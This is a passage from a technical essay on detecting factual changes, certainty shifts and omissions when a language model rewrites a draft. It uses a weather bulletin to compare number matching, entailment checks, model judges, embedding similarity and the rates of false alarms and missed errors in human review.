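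A stricter matcher could store each number with what it measures, and would then detect that 9.2 m/s is the wind speed, not the gust speed. It could also require the rewrite to contain every number in the draft. The bulletin would fail that test because it omits the humidity and the temperatures, but any other three-sentence bulletin would also fail, even if it were accurate.

Number matching can also raise false alarms. A matcher would reject "33 km/h" unless the code converts units (9.2 × 3.6 ≈ 33), and it can't match "Thursday" to 23 October without a calendar. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a fact-checking system that combines the answers of three models and then applies a rule that compares numbers. In a test, this rule rejected 136 claims, 107 of which were supported. Such a check can still be worth running on rewrites, since it takes almost no computation and can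 catch a miscopied digit that a human reader would probably overlook.

### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates how likely the premise is to entail the hypothesis, contradict it or do neither. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, used one to compare generated texts with the facts behind them. In one example, the text was "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area", and the facts were that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. To find omissions, they used the text as the premise and each fact as a hypothesis. The model gave the location a 97% probability of being entailed but the pub only 4%, because the text doesn't mention a pub. To find additions, they used the two facts together as the premise and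 the text as the hypothesis. The model gave the text only an 11% probability of being entailed, because the facts don't mention children.

The entailment method agreed with a hand-written script on whether a text had an error for 93.3% of restaurant descriptions. On encyclopedia facts, it agreed with human ratings more than 75% of the time. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements from each set and found that the method was right in 45 of the restaurant cases and 42 of the encyclopedia cases. It did much worse (70%) on human-written descriptions, which vary more in their wording. Stronger models have since replaced the one it used, but the procedure also works for a rewrite, with the draft's claims in place of the facts.

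With the draft as the premise, the check tests each claim in the rewrite, so it finds additions and alterations. With the rewrite as the premise, it tests each claim in the draft, so it finds omissions and most alterations. For the Da Nang bulletin, an entailment model that made no mistakes would give these results:

| Fault in the rewrite | Number matching | From draft to rewrite | From rewrite to draft |
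|---|---|---|---|
| A "likely" front or tropical disturbance became a front | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Wind speed became gusts | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Potential flooding became expected flooding | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Continuing rain became dry weather | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Humidity left out | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Temperatures left out | Missed | Missed | Caught |

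Checking only whether the rewrite entails the draft misses both certainty shifts, because a confident claim entails a cautious one. A developer therefore needs to check entailment in both directions and allow for rounding, since "130 mm" does not strictly entail "130.8 mm". A real model might also treat "gusts" and "wind speeds" as synonyms and miss that error in both directions.

### Splitting both texts into claims

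An entailment model that receives the whole bulletin as one hypothesis can only accept or reject all of it. Splitting it into sentences helps a little, but the first sentence still combines the front, the rain and the gusts. Splitting it into single claims shows which ones are wrong, as long as each claim keeps its context. "Gusts reach 9.2 m/s" needs its date, for example, or the model might compare it with the wind on another day.

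Hobbs and Hinson found that splitting the text into sentences helps catch errors like these. Part of their test uses multi-sentence news summaries that are typically correct except for one detail. Of 57 unsupported summaries, their system caught 33, while one of its component models, reading each summary as a whole, caught 21. The system got 15 summaries right that this model got wrong, and eight of those depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time.

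But every extra claim is another chance for a false alarm. If a checker wrongly rejects 1% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it would flag about 18% of correct reports with 20 claims.

### How accurate current checkers are

Hobbs and Hinson tested their system on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 claims from eleven datasets, each paired with a source document and a human label. About 78% of the claims are supported, so a checker could be right 78% of the time by accepting everything. The benchmark therefore uses balanced accuracy, on which that checker would score 50%:

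balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught) ÷ 2

These were the best results in mid-November 2026:

| Checker | Average over eleven datasets | News summaries of several sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 76.5% |
| nimble-v4-max (Bespoke Labs) | 79.5% | 67.6% |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 79.0% | 67.3% |
| Decider v1.2 (Perplexity) | 78.7% | 65.5% |
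| Jev 1.13.0 (TypeSafe) | 78.7% | 67.2% |

The averages are too close to rank these checkers, because the margin of error for GauntletScore alone is about one point either way. Checkers with similar averages can also make different mistakes. GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones, while one of its component models accepted 89.1% and caught only 66.6%. (Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, but they froze the system before the test and published its verdict on every claim.)

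A Writer's rewrite should usually be easier to check than these claims, because most of it closely follows the draft. The news summaries may be a better guide to the hard cases because, like rewrites, they are mostly right. Even the best system missed 24 of the 57 summaries that contained an error.

Other benchmarks also find that checkers are useful but make many errors. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) had eight models judge whether a cited source supports a claim. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.649 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.750 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the differences were within the margin of error.

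Some of a model judge's apparent mistakes depend on how strict the human annotator is. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2's labels matched one annotator's on 94.1% of claims and another's on 82.4%. The model rejected 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard for overstatement. A developer who wants to catch rewrites that turn "likely" into "certain" would probably prefer the stricter judge.

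In all of these tests, a checker judges whether a source supports a claim, which corresponds to checking whether the draft supports what the rewrite says. The tests don't measure how well a checker finds facts that the rewrite left out.

### Asking questions about both texts

Another way to look for omissions is to have a model write questions about the draft, answer them from each text and compare the answers. "How humid was it?" has an answer in the Da Nang draft but none in the bulletin, so the check finds an omission. "Was there still rain after the 23rd?" would probably reveal the discrepancy about the dry weather. But "What was the highest wind speed?" might get the answer "9.2 m/s" from both texts, and "Could there be flooding?" would get a yes from both. To find the certainty shift, the model would have to ask how likely the flooding is. Questions about the bulletin would also help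 find additions.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested a similar method on clinical notes. They paired each accurate note with a copy containing one planted error. For each consultation, a model wrote a checklist of about 25 items from the transcript and scored both notes against it. Counting ties as half, it gave the flawed note the lower score in 74% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration and in 65% when it was an omission, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

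### Model judges and missing facts

A model judge can read both texts and report any differences. A careful judge could find every fault in the Da Nang bulletin, including the certainty shifts if its prompt mentions certainty. Belem and colleagues used such a judge only to check certainty.

Judges are much worse at detecting omissions than additions or alterations. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a judge, varying whether it looked for missing content, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. The judges preferred the accurate note in 79% to 94% of pairs when the other note had additions or alterations, but in only 50% to 63% when it had omissions.

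In real systems, the judge has to decide whether to flag a note without seeing an accurate version of it. The best of the scoring judges flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the accurate ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the judges that gave verdicts rather than scores flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the accurate ones. Changing the wording of the prompt, adding votes or letting software optimise the prompt didn't make any of these judges usable. A Gemini judge did better, flagging about 20% of the notes with omissions and few of the accurate ones.

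Detection improved when Fox and colleagues had a model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the accurate ones. A single prompt that combined both steps in one call caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. According to *One note in three* (2026), a companion study, the single prompt caught 58.9% of the omissions that mattered most clinically. Both methods usually missed the deletion when a note had stated a fact twice and one mention was removed. This may matter less for a rewrite, because the reader still gets the fact.

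Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, had found the same weakness when models could see both versions. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and computer code, and asked 14 models to name the missing lines. The best model had an average F1 score of 71.2%, whereas three models scored at least 86% when they had to find inserted lines. Marking each gap with a placeholder greatly improved the results. Fu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble attending to a gap because it contains no text. The models are now old, but the later results for clinical notes suggest that the problem persists.

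Ordinary code can find a deleted line in a poem by comparing the two versions word for word, but this doesn't work for a rewrite that changes almost every sentence. For a weather report, the best approach is probably to list the draft's claims and look for each one in the rewrite. This should be easier than with a consultation because the draft is short and orderly, but nobody seems to have measured it.

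### Checking polished papers item by item

The strictest check of a stylistic rewrite comes from Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*. They were studying software that predicts whether a conference will accept a scientific paper, and needed edits that changed only a paper's style. GPT-6-Luna rewrote single paragraphs to make them more convincing, with instructions to keep every number, claim and hedge. Each edit then had to pass two checks:

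1. Code compares the numbers, equations, citations, cross-references, headings and tables in the two versions. It treats "Fig. 1" and "Figure 1" as the same, but otherwise nothing may be missing or new.
2. GPT-6.1-Sol compares the original and edited text, one item at a time. It rejects an edit that changes a claim, its scope, its strength or its attribution, including any edit that adds, removes or changes a hedge.

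Of 4,712 edits in the main sample, 90.9% passed the first check but only 70.5% passed both. The second check rejected about one in five edits in which every number was intact, even though the writer had clear instructions to preserve the meaning. The check may have been too strict in some of these cases. Yang and Wang also rewrote 28 whole papers in a pilot, and none passed, because the rewrites had changed hedges, claims of novelty or the difference between a plan and an achievement.

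The number of bad edits that got through is less certain. The second check rejected all 20 test edits in which Yang and Wang had deliberately changed the meaning but kept the numbers, though deliberate errors may be more obvious than natural ones. When Claude Opus 5.5 rechecked 1,002 items that GPT-6.1-Sol had passed, it rejected 30. One of the researchers judged that 13 of those items were invalid and one was uncertain. If the uncertain one counts, GPT-6.1-Sol wrongly passed about 1.4% of the items. The true rate could be higher, since this method can't find errors that both models missed.

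The same researcher also read 20 of the accepted style edits and found nothing wrong. With a sample that small, the true rate of bad edits could be as high as 13.9% (at 95% confidence). Yang and Wang acknowledge that none of their checks measures how many natural errors go undetected.

This procedure would suit a Writer that changes the tone of a report but not its length. It would reject a rewrite that changed "a likely front or tropical disturbance" to "a front", or "a potential for localized flooding" to "flooding is expected". For short bulletins, a developer would have to relax the first check to let the Writer leave out numbers.

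### Why high similarity is weak evidence

Some researchers judge whether a rewrite has kept the meaning by comparing embeddings. If a and b are the embeddings of the two texts, their cosine similarity is:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two texts' embeddings is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed et al., 2025) used this measure on 400 Arabic articles that ten models had polished to different degrees. The paper took any score above 90% as a sign that the article had kept its meaning. At the lightest setting, nine of the ten models averaged above 92%.

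The paper based its 90% threshold for "same meaning" on one pair of English sentences, "He began working this morning" and "He began working today morning", which scored 96.5% with one embedding model and 97.6% with another. This example shows that two texts with the same meaning can score below 100%, but not that two texts scoring above 90% have the same meaning. Showing that would have required testing sentences that differ in a fact, such as "this morning" and "yesterday morning". The paper was mainly about AI detectors and didn't check individual facts.

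A simplified calculation shows how little one changed sentence can matter. Suppose that an article has 20 sentences, that each has an embedding of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and that the article's embedding is their sum. If a rewrite replaces one sentence with something completely unrelated, the two articles still share 19 of their 20 sentences:

cos(a, b) = 19 ÷ (√20 × √20) = 0.95

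Replacing two sentences would lower the score to exactly 90%. Real embedding models are more complicated, but sentences from the same article usually resemble each other, so the real score could be higher. Changing "may" to "will" is a much smaller edit than replacing a sentence. General similarity measures also agreed only moderately with the specialised programs in DELEGATE-52.

A score designed for factual consistency can have the same weakness. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), models rewrote 504 scientific papers to sound more confident or less confident. AlignScore, an automatic consistency checker, gave the more confident versions 0.965 out of 1, about the same as versions rewritten to sound like a native speaker (0.963). The less confident versions scored 0.895. The scores are high partly because 57% to 80% of the sentences, depending on the version, were identical to the originals.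 An average over so many unchanged sentences can hide a few important changes.

### What an alarm means for human review

Even a good checker raises many false alarms if most reports are correct. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of reports contain a changed fact. A checker has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80% of these reports, and a specificity of 95%, so it passes 95% of the others. For 10,000 reports, the results are:

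| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed fact | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| No changed fact | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 875 alarms, about 46%, point to real errors. The 100 reports that pass with an error are 1% of all reports.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the Writer makes mistakes. If 1% of reports contained a changed fact, 14% of the alarms would be real, and if 15% did, 74% would be. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard from October 2026 on which the newest models from four leading companies had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising documents, so assuming a rate of 5% is not especially pessimistic.

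The assumed specificity may be optimistic because it applies to whole reports. If a checker's mistakes were independent, it would have to accept about 99.7% of supported claims to pass 95% of correct reports with 20 claims each. GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims on its benchmark. At that rate, about 2% of such reports would pass, although claims in a faithful rewrite should be easier to accept than the benchmark's.

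Omissions are even harder to detect. If 5% of reports had an omission and the checker performed like the pipeline that Fox and colleagues built (24.6% sensitivity and 97.3% specificity), about a third of the reports it flagged would actually have one. It would catch only about a quarter of the reports with omissions, and about 3.8% of all reports would pass with an undetected one.

In the main example, human reviewers would have to read fewer than 9% of the reports. If they resolved every alarm correctly, the share of reports with a changed fact would fall from 5% to 1%. But more than half of the alarms would be false, and reviewers who see many false alarms may start to dismiss the real ones. Showing them the suspicious claim next to the matching sentence from the draft would help them decide in a few seconds.

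Reviewers should also read a random sample of the reports that passed, because the checker raises no alarm for the errors it misses. In the example, a sample of 300 would contain about three errors. For flood warnings and other claims that could put people in danger, it seems safer to have someone compare every rewrite with its draft.

Human reviewers miss errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so human reviewers may be most useful for checking omissions, where model judges are weakest.

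### Correcting errors automatically

A system could also try to repair a flagged report. Sukhorukov and colleagues propose a loop in which a critic would flag disagreements with the weather tables, and a corrector would then rephrase a trend, remove a keyword or improve a warning. They also want a collection of forecasts and professional discussions with a list of error types, including missed events, trends in the wrong direction and warnings that are too strong or too weak. They have not yet built the loop or the collection.

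Like the Evaluator in EarthReach, this critic would compare a text with data. It could catch the Manila keyword "warm_anomaly" if it ran before the Writer, but it would then miss all of the Writer's mistakes. If it ran afterwards, it could catch the faults involving gusts and dry weather in the Da Nang bulletin. It would probably miss the other two faults, which only a comparison with the draft would reveal.

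The corrector is another rewriting step, so it can introduce new errors. If the critic objects to "dry by 25 October", the corrector might write "heavy rain continues until 25 October", which is wrong in the other direction. Omissions are especially risky to correct. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models with 7 to 14 billion parameters reviewed lists of acceptable answers. They found two missing answers only 10% to 15% of the time, and they added about one wrong answer per list even when nothing was missing. A corrector told only to restore missing facts might do the same, so it would be safer to give it the exact claim from the draft.

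In the hypothetical example above, automatic correction could do more harm than good if few reports had errors. Suppose the corrector fixes every real error in the flagged reports but introduces a new one in 10% of the reports it edits. With 875 flagged reports, it removes 400 errors and adds about 88, so the number of faulty reports among the 10,000 falls from 500 to 188. If only 0.5% of reports had an error before correction, the checker would flag about 538 reports, nearly all of them correct. The corrector would then fix 40 errors and add about 54, and the number of faulty reports would rise from 50 to 64.

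Running the checks again after each correction would catch some of the new errors. Restoring the original wording is simpler, and Yang and Wang did this in one of their tests when a polished paragraph failed. For Da Nang, the software would replace the sentence about dry weather with the draft's sentence about decreasing rain. The bulletin would sound less polished at that point, and somebody should still check it as a whole, because sentences that are fine separately can clash. When Yang and Wang combined up to eight approved edits in one paper, 25 of the 708 combinations failed the check on the full text.
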